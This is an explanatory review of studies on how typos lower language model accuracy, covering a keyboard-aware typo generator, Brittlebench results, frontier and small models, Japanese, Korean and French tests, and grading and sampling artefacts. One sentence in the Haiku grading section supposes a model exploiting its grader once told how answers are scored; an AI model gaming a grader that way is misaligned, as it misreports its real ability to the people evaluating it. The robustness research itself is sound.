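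Spelling differences are not always errors. Sperduti and Moreo note in their survey that sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation", because "misspelling" assumes that the writer has made a mistake. A dialect spelling can express where someone comes from, and "labour" and "labor" are both correct. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that a system should handle both forms about equally well. Correcting everything to one standard would be a crude way to achieve this, since it can erase dialect that matters to the meaning.

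The other reason is to measure models accurately. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single type of meaning-preserving change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. The changes included extra spaces and paraphrases as well as typos, and models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. Still, a company that chooses a model from a ranking based on clean text may not get the best one for customers who type carelessly. Publishing scores with and without typos would help, whether or not typo robustness is a safety property.

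This view fits the US risk framework described earlier, which lists safety separately from robustness. It is sensible for most uses of language models, such as drafting emails or summarising reports, but harder to defend in medicine. If patients with dyslexia get worse advice about chest pain than other patients do, the service is unfair and some of them may die as a result.

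## How much strong models still lose when the input contains typos

The best models that researchers have tested still lose accuracy when prompts contain typos. Two studies tested frontier models, the most capable on the market at the time, which lost about 4 to 15 percentage points on average. One study altered about as many words as an ordinary phone user would mistype, and the other altered about half the words. The newest frontier model in either study is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and developers have released stronger models since.

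Small open models, which anyone can download and run, have a longer record, and the most careful work on realistic typos used them.

### A program that types badly

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates a person typing on a physical keyboard. It works as follows:

1. It multiplies the number of words in the text by the chosen typo rate and rounds the result. A 20-word question at a rate of 10% gets two typos.
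2. It picks a word at random. The chance is proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word has 1.5 times the chance of a four-letter one. It skips one-letter words and numbers.
3. It picks the kind of error. Insertions have a probability of 15.25%, and replacements, deletions and transpositions have 28.25% each.
4. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, because people rarely get that one wrong. The weight rises evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last.
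5. It makes the change. Replacements and insertions use a key directly to the left or right of the correct one. Transpositions swap two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them.
6. It checks that the word has really changed, halves that word's chance of getting another typo, and repeats the process until the text has enough errors.

For example, the program can turn "tablet" into "tabelt", because the right hand types the "l" and the left hand the "e", but not into "tbalet", because the left hand types both the "a" and the "b".

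The way typos are generated makes a big difference to the results. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, school mathematics problems in four languages at a typo rate of 40%. It scored 42.7 with MulTypo's errors and 36.2 with errors collected from Wikipedia's edit history, some of which replace a word with one of a different meaning. It scored 26.0 with the same four kinds of error as MulTypo's but generated without regard to the keyboard layout. At a typo rate of 10%, the three scores were 53.8, 53.3 and 46.9. A test that uses random noise can therefore greatly overstate the harm that real typos do.

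### What small models lose

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models: three sizes from each of three families, before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering multiple-choice questions, solving school mathematics problems and translating. The table gives the average losses of the instruction-tuned models at a typo rate of 10%. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The drops in points are calculated from the published relative drops and scores.

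| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9%, or 2.4 points | 5.7%, or 2.9 points | 3.7%, or 2.3 points |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5%, or 1.7 points | 7.9%, or 2.5 points | 4.3%, or 1.7 points |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7%, or 1.7 points | 8.2%, or 4.0 points | 5.7%, or 2.9 points |

The largest and smallest Gemma models lost almost the same number of points to typos, but the largest had a much smaller relative drop because it started from a higher score, about 61 against 24. The drop in points better reflects how many users get a worse answer because of typos, and by that measure size hardly helped. The comparison somewhat favors the small models, because many of their correct multiple-choice answers are presumably lucky guesses, and typos don't make a guess less likely to be right. In the Qwen family, neither measure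 improved steadily with size.

Higher accuracy on clean input doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 open models at sorting requests by what the user wants. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean input, 71.8%, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. The exact ratio is unreliable because the test used 500 requests and a single random set of typos. Still, typos were clearly the most damaging of the four changes tested, while writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm.

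The loss also depends on the task. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, typos in 10% of words only slightly reduced the Qwen models' ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Typos in 70% of words reduced their accuracy on school mathematics from around 40% to around 27%. One likely reason is that a mathematics problem often states each fact only once, so a model that misreads a word can't recover it from the rest of the problem. Another is that a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, but is unlikely to guess correctly when the answer could be any number.

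The researchers also tested the models on 60 much harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in five languages. Accuracy fell for nearly every Qwen3 model and language as the typo rate rose, and the 8-billion-parameter model held up better than the smaller ones. Each problem accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences mean little.

Instruction tuning raised scores without making the models more robust. The tuned Gemma models' scores on school mathematics fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as untuned ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may even make models more brittle, but the evidence is fairly weak, since a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and altered input.

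The effect of language was larger. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models lost 17.5% of their score in Bengali and 5.6% in English. The Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian, but in English they scored 2.0% higher with typos than without. Typos presumably don't help with mathematics, so that gain suggests that differences of a point or so in these averages may be noise. Averaged over the three families, the loss in English was only about 2%. In translation, too, typos did less harm when the source text was in English than when the models were translating into English from another language.

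### Frontier models with errors in half the words

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used Brittlebench to test two commercial frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The main results are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. The default settings give each word a 50% chance of a typo and each character a 50% chance, so an affected word may contain several errors. These settings produce many more errors than ordinary typing does.

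| Model | Clean score | Score with typos | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 4.3 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 9.3 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 7.5 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 7.5 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 21.4% |

The paper's main table gives each model's largest drop among six word-level changes, which include typos, extra spaces between words, deleting small words such as "the", and splitting words in two. GPT-5's largest drop was 9.32 points, from typos. Opus 4.5's was 6.49 points, from extra spaces, and it lost 4.28 points to typos. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in many academic subjects, Opus 4.5 lost only about 2% when half the words had typos, so someone who mistypes one word in ten probably has little to worry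 about on questions of that kind.

GPT-5's result is harder to interpret. OpenAI lets users choose how much the model reasons before it answers, and Romanou and colleagues chose the minimum, as they say many evaluators do to save computing costs. At that setting, GPT-5 scored lower on the clean questions than Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, so this clearly wasn't GPT-5 at its best. It also lost about 5 points when another language model merely reworded the questions, while Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point. Some of GPT-5's loss under typos may therefore come from a sensitivity to any change in the input.

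The averages also depend heavily on which benchmarks go into them. When the researchers repeatedly drew six benchmarks at random from their set, allowing repeats, 95% of the estimates for the worst word-level drop fell between 4.1 and 17.2 points for GPT-5 and between 4.2 and 10.1 points for Opus 4.5. The apparent difference between the two models could easily shrink or grow with other benchmarks.

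Frontier models still lost points to typos in these results. Opus 4.5 lost the least of the eight, but GPT-5 did no better than models that are probably a tiny fraction of its size. Among the open models, larger models lost somewhat fewer points than smaller ones in the same family, but even the 70-billion-parameter Llamas lost more than 7.

Romanou and colleagues also tested tasks that require longer answers. On a programming benchmark, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, mostly because the model copied broken words from the prompt into its code, which then didn't run. Such failures are a nuisance for a programmer, but they aren't evidence that the model misunderstood the problem.

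### Unstable answers and rankings

The brittleness score defined earlier is the share of the variance in a model's results that comes from different versions of the same question. To get one score per model, Romanou and colleagues add up the variances over all benchmarks *b* before dividing:

Brittleness = Σ_b V_prompt,b ÷ Σ_b V_total,b

The score was about one half for most open models and above one quarter for the two commercial models. These figures cover every kind of change in Brittlebench, including reworded questions and stray quotation marks, so typos account for only part of them.

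The brittleness score is also hard to compare between models of different ability. Suppose each question comes in two versions and the result changes on 8% of questions. V_prompt is then 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. For a model that is right half the time, the total variance is 0.25 and brittleness is 8%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the total variance is only 0.0475 and brittleness is 42%. Both models are equally inconsistent in the sense that matters to users, but the stronger one gets a far worse score because it has few consistent failures, so the inconsistent ones account for more of its total variance. Romanou and colleagues notice a related effect in MMLU, where many models now do similarly well. It is one of the benchmarks where wording accounts for more than half of the variance.

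The finding that a single change altered model rankings in 63% of cases comes only from the six open models. Typos had a moderate effect on the rankings. The average correlation between rankings with and without typos was 0.82, about what results when one of six models moves two places. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the correlation rose to 0.95, roughly what results when two neighbouring models swap places. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt changed the rankings considerably more than typos did.

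### Frontier models with errors in one word out of ten

Zhu and colleagues used typo rates closer to real life. Their four benchmarks cover yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical problems with two possible solutions (PIQA), choosing the best continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They compared two kinds of typo, hitting a neighbouring key and swapping adjacent letters, with a harmless control, inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know".

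The table gives average percentage accuracy over the four benchmarks, with one letter or pair of letters wrong in 10% of words. The open models answered 1,000 questions per benchmark, and the OpenAI models answered 100.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
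| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

The control worked as intended. Fillers left the open models' accuracy almost unchanged, so the losses don't come simply from longer or untidier prompts.

The OpenAI models lost 5 to 9 points to swapped letters, while the small open models lost 13 to 17. The gap was smaller for neighbouring-key errors, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning lost as much to them as any open model. OpenAI's newer models show little sign of progress over its older ones. GPT-4o, released in 2024, lost 8 points to neighbouring-key errors and 6 to swaps, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 9 and 5. With 100 questions per benchmark, differences that small could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 without reasoning even gained 3 points on HellaSwag when letters were out of order.

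In a separate check, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its score by about 1 point on both BoolQ and GSM8K, and swaps lowered its GSM8K score by 13. On harder algebra problems, it lost 6 to 8 points with typos, but it also lost 4 with the supposedly harmless fillers, which gives some idea of the noise in samples of this size.

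These losses are much larger than those Zhao and colleagues found at the same nominal rate. Gemma 2 9B lost 15% of its clean score to neighbouring-key errors and 21% to swaps, whereas the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 3.7% to MulTypo's errors. The contrast is even stronger at higher rates. When Zhu and colleagues put wrong-key errors in 30% of words, all four open models scored between 45% and 51% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. At a MulTypo rate of 40%, Gemma 3 4B still scored about 65 on four-option reading questions.

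Differences in tasks and models probably aren't the whole explanation. MulTypo doesn't alter numbers or first letters, whereas Zhu and colleagues allow errors in numbers too, so some of the points lost in their tests may come from errors that changed the questions themselves. Until that is settled, the losses for GPT-5.4 are better read as an upper estimate of how much ordinary typos lower scores.

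In an older study, Suresh and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, fell from 82.1% to 74.9% on MMLU when 5% of words had single-letter typos, and to 68.8% when 75% did. If typos alone caused the first drop of about 7 points, it is strange that fifteen times as many lowered the score by only another 6. Some other difference between the clean and altered runs may have contributed to the first drop, but the published figures aren't enough to identify it.

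### Whether reasoning protects a model

The two studies with frontier models appear to conflict on whether a model that thinks before answering will notice a typo and work out what the user meant.

Romanou and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They compared its accuracy on clean questions and on versions that contained typos, lacked small words or had extra spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without chain of thought (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%), so reasoning removed about 15% of the loss. The test covered 83,870 questions, enough to make this small difference statistically significant. These drops are smaller than the ones in the main results partly because the researchers left out every question where they couldn't extract an answer.

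They also had GPT-5 grade the quality of Opus 4.5's reasoning from 0 to 100. The grade was two or three points lower on the altered questions, and answers with better reasoning were more often correct. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps only if the altered text doesn't spoil it.

Zhu and colleagues found that turning on GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning raised the loss caused by neighbouring-key errors from 9.3 points to 14.7. On HellaSwag, the model lost 23 points with reasoning and 6 without. They suggest that the model carries an early misreading through a long chain of reasoning instead of correcting it, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to its internal workings.

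The studies don't flatly contradict each other, because they differ in almost every respect:

- **Errors.** Two of the three changes in the Opus 4.5 test leave the spelling of every remaining word intact, and the results don't separate typos from the rest.
- **Type of reasoning.** Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning because the prompt asked it to, while OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to reason at length before it replies.
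- **Sample size.** GPT-5.4 answered 400 questions in each condition. Treated as separate samples, its scores of 81.5% and 75.8% on mistyped questions are about two standard errors apart, so chance could just about explain the difference.
- **Questions.** A typo in a number can turn a mathematics problem into a different one. A model that carefully solves the new problem then gets no credit.

Results can also appear to disagree depending on whether they are measured by the drop in accuracy or by the accuracy that remains. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 school mathematics problems, asking first for a direct answer and then for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 42% to 90% on clean problems and from 40% to 70% on problems with swapped letters. It therefore made the model much more accurate on mistyped problems, even though the drop caused by typos grew from 2 points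 to 20. GPT-5.4, by contrast, was less accurate on the mistyped questions with reasoning than without it.

The Opus 4.5 result deserves more weight because of its size, and it supports the conclusion that reasoning helps a little. The claim that reasoning makes typos more harmful needs a larger test. If it held up, it would undermine Brittlebench's assumption that GPT-5's score under minimal reasoning is a lower bound on what the model could do.

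### Japanese, Korean and French

A small typing slip can cause a large error in Japanese text. People usually type words phonetically in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor converts them into Japanese characters. Someone who types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) gets a meaningless string of characters with a stray "k" at the end.

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated this process by converting part of each question into Latin letters, adding the typo and converting the result back. They tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions and altered about 10% of the eligible text. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% when keystrokes were in the wrong order, and to 54.2% when a keystroke was wrong.

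Choosing the wrong word with the same sound during conversion lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average. In one example, the question began with "2024 original sin" instead of "currently, in 2024", and the model still named the right games console. The rest of the sentence evidently gave it enough context, as it would a human reader.

Larger models weren't more robust in this test. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B lost 6.5 points to misordered keystrokes and 9.3 to wrong ones, while the smallest model lost about 2 points to each. But the smallest model scored only 35% on clean questions with four options, where guessing would score about 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

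Korean has a similar complication because its letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, and one wrong letter changes the whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) extends its tests to two large models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In both, wrong letters consistently lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did. The paper concludes that a lack of scale doesn't cause the weakness. Repeating the benchmark with a new random choice of syllables to alter moved the average by at most 0.07 points.

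The losses in French were smaller. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), the heavier of two levels of keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of six models by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. Within each family, the larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their stated probabilities, measured partly by the Brier score, did not necessarily hold up better than that of the small models. A larger model might therefore answer mistyped questions correctly about as often as correctly typed ones, while its stated probabilities become a worse guide to how far users should trust its answers. Most of these studies measure only accuracy, so they would not detect this change.

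### Typos in the instruction

Most typo tests alter the question and leave the instruction around it clean, but people mistype instructions too. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* tests six models, including GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on mistyped instructions. It adds errors to instructions such as "Translate this from German to English" but leaves the language names and the text for translation unchanged. At the most severe realistic level, the instruction begins "Tranzlate dhiss from".

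Spelling errors did more harm than clumsy or informal phrasing. The correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original was 0.77 for uniformly random letter errors, 0.49 for realistic spelling errors and 0.18 for awkward phrasing. The choice of instruction mattered more than most realistic errors, so a well-chosen instruction with a few typos could beat a poorly chosen one with none.

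The translations themselves usually changed little. Scores fell mainly because the models followed the instruction less exactly, for instance by adding "here is your translation", repeating the source text or explaining their word choices. Sometimes they answered in the wrong language. GPT-4o mini was an exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Even when random errors made the instruction unreadable to people, the models often produced a valid translation, apparently because the two language names and a sentence in one of them made the task obvious.

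How much such errors matter depends on whether a person or a program receives the output. A person can easily skip an unwanted introduction to a translation, but a program designed to receive only the translation may pass the extra words on to a customer or fail to parse the output. An automatic grader may mark a good translation as bad.

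## Whether the tests measure fragility or damage to the question

Typos can lower a model's score even if the model reads as well as a careful person would. The typo may have removed something the answer depends on, the grading program may have mishandled the reply, or the drop may be due to chance. Each of these has distorted published results, so a measured drop is usually an upper estimate of the model's weakness, though some errors make the weakness look smaller than it is.

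### Errors in numbers

If a typo in a school mathematics problem changes the number of eggs a farmer sells from 48 to 84, a person would work out the answer for 84 eggs, which would not match the answer key. Zhu and colleagues point out that an altered number is still a valid number, so nothing in the text shows the error and no spelling checker could undo it.

One study tested how much damaged numbers matter by taking mathematics problems that four open models had solved on clean input and swapping neighbouring characters in one word in ten. Across 237 observations, 77% of answers turned wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when no swap did. The study then estimated the effect of a damaged number while holding constant the share of tokens altered and an internal measure of how strongly the model focused on those tokens. Of these three factors, only the damaged number made a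 detectable difference.

How much of the total loss comes from damaged numbers depends on how often the swaps hit a number. If they did so in a quarter of the problems (an invented figure), 44% of all answers would turn wrong, and damaged numbers would account for 11 of those 44 points, leaving 33 to be explained by something else.

Part of that 33% is probably real weakness. A mathematics problem also depends on words such as "each" and "left", and a reader can usually recognise those with two letters swapped. But the sample contains only problems that the models had solved on clean input, so the results could only get worse. The models presumably only just got some of these problems right, and any change to the prompt might have made those answers wrong. Testing the same problems with a harmless change, such as an added "um", would show how many answers were that fragile.

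The 77% figure also needs careful interpretation. In the other 23% of cases, the model gave the original answer even though a number had changed. The number may not have mattered, or the model may have remembered the problem from its training data. If it remembered the problem, the test gives it credit for ignoring what the user wrote.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used problems with an irrelevant sentence added and put the swaps either in the text needed for the answer or in an irrelevant passage of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points in the first case and by 2.5 in the second, too little to distinguish from no effect. This suggests that the damage comes from errors in text the answer depends on, rather than from misspelt words in general. But that text presumably includes the numbers, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy fell because numbers were lost or because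 words were misread.

### Realistic errors and random noise

MulTypo, the typo generator of Zhao and colleagues, does not change numbers. They accept that this makes the errors slightly less realistic, because they want the results to reflect robustness to typos rather than the effect of altered values.

The choice of typo generator seems to matter a great deal at high typo rates. On MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8 with MulTypo's errors at a rate of 70% and only 12.0 with random ones. The realism of MulTypo's errors may not explain the whole difference. Zhao and colleagues say only that the random generator applies the same four kinds of error without regard to the keyboard, so it may have changed numbers, which MulTypo leaves alone. If it did, part of the gap comes from problems whose correct answers no longer matched the answer key.

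The results on other tasks fit that suspicion fairly well. At a rate of 40%, the two kinds of error lowered Gemma's score on judging whether one sentence follows from another to almost the same level, 49.3 and 48.8. In a separate test of Qwen3 4B, random errors did significantly more harm than MulTypo's in mathematics at every rate, but not at any rate in the sentence task. Random errors also did more harm at every rate in reading comprehension, where fewer answers depend on a number, so the realism of MulTypo's errors probably also makes them less harmful.

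Realistic errors can still damage the question itself. With errors collected from Wikipedia's edit history, Gemma scored 16.4 on MGSM at the 70% rate, not much better than with random noise. People made those edits, but some replace a word with one that has a different meaning. MulTypo can do this too, because it replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard without checking whether the result is another real word. It could turn a question about a sick "cat" into one about a sick "car".

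### What people thought of the altered prompts

The most direct check is to show people the altered prompts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, a Harvard study of prompts with typos, imitation second-language English, or both. They used MulTypo to add the typos and tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models on six benchmarks.

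For the typo check, the research team drew 45 prompts from the six benchmarks and made three versions of each, each with a different typo rate. Two members compared each version with the original and judged whether it kept the overall meaning and whether it kept the key information needed for the task. A third member settled disagreements. A prompt counted as preserved only if both answers were yes.

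The table sets their verdicts beside the four models' accuracy on GSM8K, the English school mathematics benchmark.

| Typo rate | Prompts that kept their task | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8 | 95.5 | 87.2 | 76.9 |
| 10% | 88.3% | 95.5 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 74.2 |
| 40% | 76.7% | 94.3 | 92.2 | 79.0 | 69.2 |
| 70% | 63.3% | 91.0 | 88.9 | 68.1 | 58.1 |

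By this standard, more than one prompt in ten no longer posed its original task at a typo rate close to that of ordinary phone typing, even though MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. The sample is small, and the percentages give each benchmark equal weight, so one prompt from a less sampled benchmark moves the result by more than 3 points. Still, a study that treats all its altered prompts as equivalent to the originals is probably wrong about some of them.

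The raters also seem to have been stricter than the task required. They judged that more than a third of prompts lost their task at the 70% rate, yet GPT-5.2 lost only 5.8 points. This may partly be because the verdicts cover all six benchmarks, and mathematics problems with intact numbers may have survived better than average. But the raters also judged whether a prompt kept its key information, and we would need to know whether it could still be solved to tell if a wrong answer is the model's fault.

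Romanou and colleagues reported a far more reassuring figure for Brittlebench, despite its high typo rate. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three expert annotators also labelled the riskiest kinds, including typos. In 99.8% of the judged cases, all crucial information was kept. That average includes changes such as blank lines around the prompt, which could hardly remove anything, so it is weak evidence about typos alone. Brittlebench's standard is also narrower, since it covers only the information needed to reach the expected answer.

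### Using a strong model to estimate the damage

The GSM8K scores also help separate damage to the question from weakness in the model. If a typo makes a problem unanswerable, every model should fail on it. GPT-5.2 lost 5.8 points at the 70% rate, so the typos probably made no more than about 6% of the problems unanswerable. Llama 3 8B lost 18.8 points on the same benchmark at the same rate, so roughly 13 of those points must come from the model's own difficulty with misspelt text.

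This reasoning fails if GPT-5.2 has memorized the problems. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model that has memorized an answer can give it even when the question is unreadable. Using new problems would avoid this.

At a nominal rate of 10%, Llama 3 8B lost 2.7 points on GSM8K in the Harvard study. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which allowed errors in numbers, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points to neighbouring-key errors and 28 to swaps. GPT-5.2 lost 1.3 points in the Harvard study, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning off lost 4 points to neighbouring-key errors and 15 to swaps in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. This supports the earlier suspicion that damaged numbers inflated the losses in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. MulTypo's rule about first letters and the different prompts and models may also contribute, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this wide on their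 own.

### Typos combined with second-language English

Real users can write unusual grammar and make typos in the same message. To imitate second-language English, Liu and colleagues used a program that rewrites prompts by rule, for example by dropping articles or changing the word order, with settings for eight first languages. They compared the losses with an interaction score:

δ = (Δ_ESL + Δ_Typo) − Δ_Comb

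Δ_ESL is the drop from the clean score with the rewritten grammar alone, Δ_Typo is the drop with typos alone, and Δ_Comb is the drop with both. δ is zero if the two separate losses add up to the combined loss, positive if the combination did less harm than their sum, and negative if it did more.

For GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, with the Arabic setting and a typo rate of 70%, the rewriting alone lowered the score from 96.8 to 71.7, a drop of 25.1 points. Typos alone lowered the score by 5.8 points, and both together lowered it to 64.6, a drop of 32.2. So δ = 25.1 + 5.8 − 32.2 = −1.3 points, which means the two effects were close to additive.

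Most of the averages were near zero as well. δ was 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a text. The clearest exception was Llama 3 8B on the knowledge test MMLU, at 11.2 points. This may be because the model's score had already fallen towards the 25% it would get by guessing and had little room to fall further. Results on the open-ended benchmarks varied more from model to model.

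An additive result doesn't show whether the model is fragile or the questions were damaged. Suppose the rewriting ruins a share *p* of the questions a model could answer, and typos independently ruin a share *q*. Both changes ruin some of the same questions, but each question can only be lost once, so the combined loss is *p* + *q* − *pq*. When the losses are small, *pq* is tiny and δ is close to zero, so a model that reads perfectly would give the same result as a fragile one.

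The rewriting probably did a lot of this kind of damage. Raters judged that only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts preserved the original task, depending on the language setting. The 25-point drop in the example is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.2 serves Arabic speakers badly. Liu and colleagues also say that their prompts don't represent real language communities.

### How a grading program made typos look helpful

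Grading can distort a result even if the typos damage none of the questions. The best documented case is the Haiku experiment described earlier, in which a small Claude model appeared to get better at programming as typos increased. *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up* describes how the experimenters found the cause.

The researchers added typos to BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at rates of up to 16% of characters. At the highest rate, the score of Opus, Anthropic's larger model, fell 9%, while Haiku's rose 22%. Haiku's answers also got shorter, which is evidence against the researchers' first explanation, that hard-to-read text made Haiku try harder, much as some studies found that students remember more from text in an awkward font. More effort should have produced longer answers.

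Next they checked whether small models in general behaved this way. Two versions of Haiku did, but small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families did not. Haiku behaved this way on only one benchmark. On two others, one of mixed reasoning tasks and one of hard science questions, its scores fell with typos, as one would expect.

Haiku's accuracy rose as typos increased, and the experimenters found the cause only when they went back to the logs. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the grading program checked only the last. As typos increased, Haiku wrote a single block more often, so the program was more likely to check the right code. Once the experimenters graded every block, accuracy no longer rose with typos.

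They had written the grading program themselves because the existing ones didn't suit a test with added typos. BigCodeBench's official program takes the longest valid block of Python, and another widely used program takes the first block, so the same answer could pass under one and fail under the other. Changing only the grading program raised Haiku's score by 22 points, more than most of the losses from typos reported in this literature.

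The experimenters investigated because the result was absurd. If typos had made Haiku write more blocks instead of fewer, the same fault would have lowered accuracy, and probably nobody would have questioned it. The post suggests telling the model how its answer will be graded, although this could encourage it to exploit the grader.

It also describes models as "mostly robust" at the human typo rate, which it puts at about 3%. That description is based on a chart, not a formal test, but it agrees with the small losses the Harvard study found at low typo rates.

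### Other problems with grading

The grading in the Harvard study probably exaggerates one of the losses. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as including a certain word, and a program checks the answer. At a typo rate of 70%, GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. Liu and colleagues note that typos can alter the keywords the program looks for. If a user asks for a text containing "tabelt", a model that copies the word as typed fails a check for "tablet".

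On AlpacaFarm, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer, the same typo rate lowered GPT-5.2's score only from 92.2% to 91.4%. The paper's results could therefore support calling GPT-5.2 either robust or fragile.

Automated judges make errors of their own. Liu and colleagues had people rate 96 answers from MT-Bench, a test of conversation that a language model scores from 0 to 5. The model's scores correlated only 0.44 with the human ratings. On average, the judge scored answers 0.37 points higher than people did on clean prompts and 0.32 points lower on prompts with typos. The 0.69-point gap between these two errors is larger than the biggest loss the judge measured from typos alone, 0.52 points at the 70% rate. The gap may be a fluke, since each group had only 24 answers and the questions differed between groups. But if it is real, the judge's errors could account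 for the whole loss.

Length limits can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues allowed 100 tokens for each answer on the multiple-choice and mathematics benchmarks, and marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't interpret it. Zhao and colleagues allowed 200 tokens for step-by-step mathematics. A model that first restates a garbled question or asks what the user meant could reach the limit before it answers, though asking might be the best response to a person with a real question.

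### Chance variation

In the earlier example of 100 questions, typos turned 10 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, so the score fell by 4 points. Chance alone could easily explain that loss. If typos had no net effect, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference would have a standard error of √16 = 4. The loss is therefore only one standard error. With 400 questions and the same proportions, it would be two standard errors, which is about where researchers usually start to take a result seriously.

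When Zhu and colleagues tested open models, scores typically varied by less than 1 point between random seeds, but the supposedly harmless fillers lowered some scores by up to 1.9 points and raised others by up to 2.2.

Brittlebench has far more questions, but Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they call their estimate of prompt variance an upper bound. The possible overestimate depends on how often the model is unsure. Suppose a model always gets 75% of questions right, always gets 15% wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 10% right, whatever the wording. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The questions it is unsure about contribute about 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 to the variance within questions. Its brittleness score would be 0.025 / 0.16, or about 16%, although wording has no effect on the model.

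The two commercial models scored above 25% and most of the open ones scored about 50%, so random variation of this size wouldn't explain everything. Random variation also matters less for Claude Opus 4.5, which Romanou and colleagues ran at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

### The first 5% of typos

The oddest typo results are the MMLU scores from Suresh and colleagues, mentioned earlier. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of words had typos and only about 6 more at 75%. Between those levels, each additional 5% of words lowered the score by about 0.4 points on average, roughly a seventeenth of the initial drop. Llama 3.1 8B lost even more at 5%, falling from 66.7% to 51.0%.

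Damaged numbers can't be the reason, because the typo program left numerals alone. It sometimes changed capital letters, but it did so at every typo rate. Chance is also an unlikely reason, since the scores are averages over five random sets of typos.

One possibility is that a model saw the question in training and recalls the answer from its exact wording, since MMLU is an old and widely copied benchmark. A single typo might disrupt that recall, and further typos would then do little extra harm.

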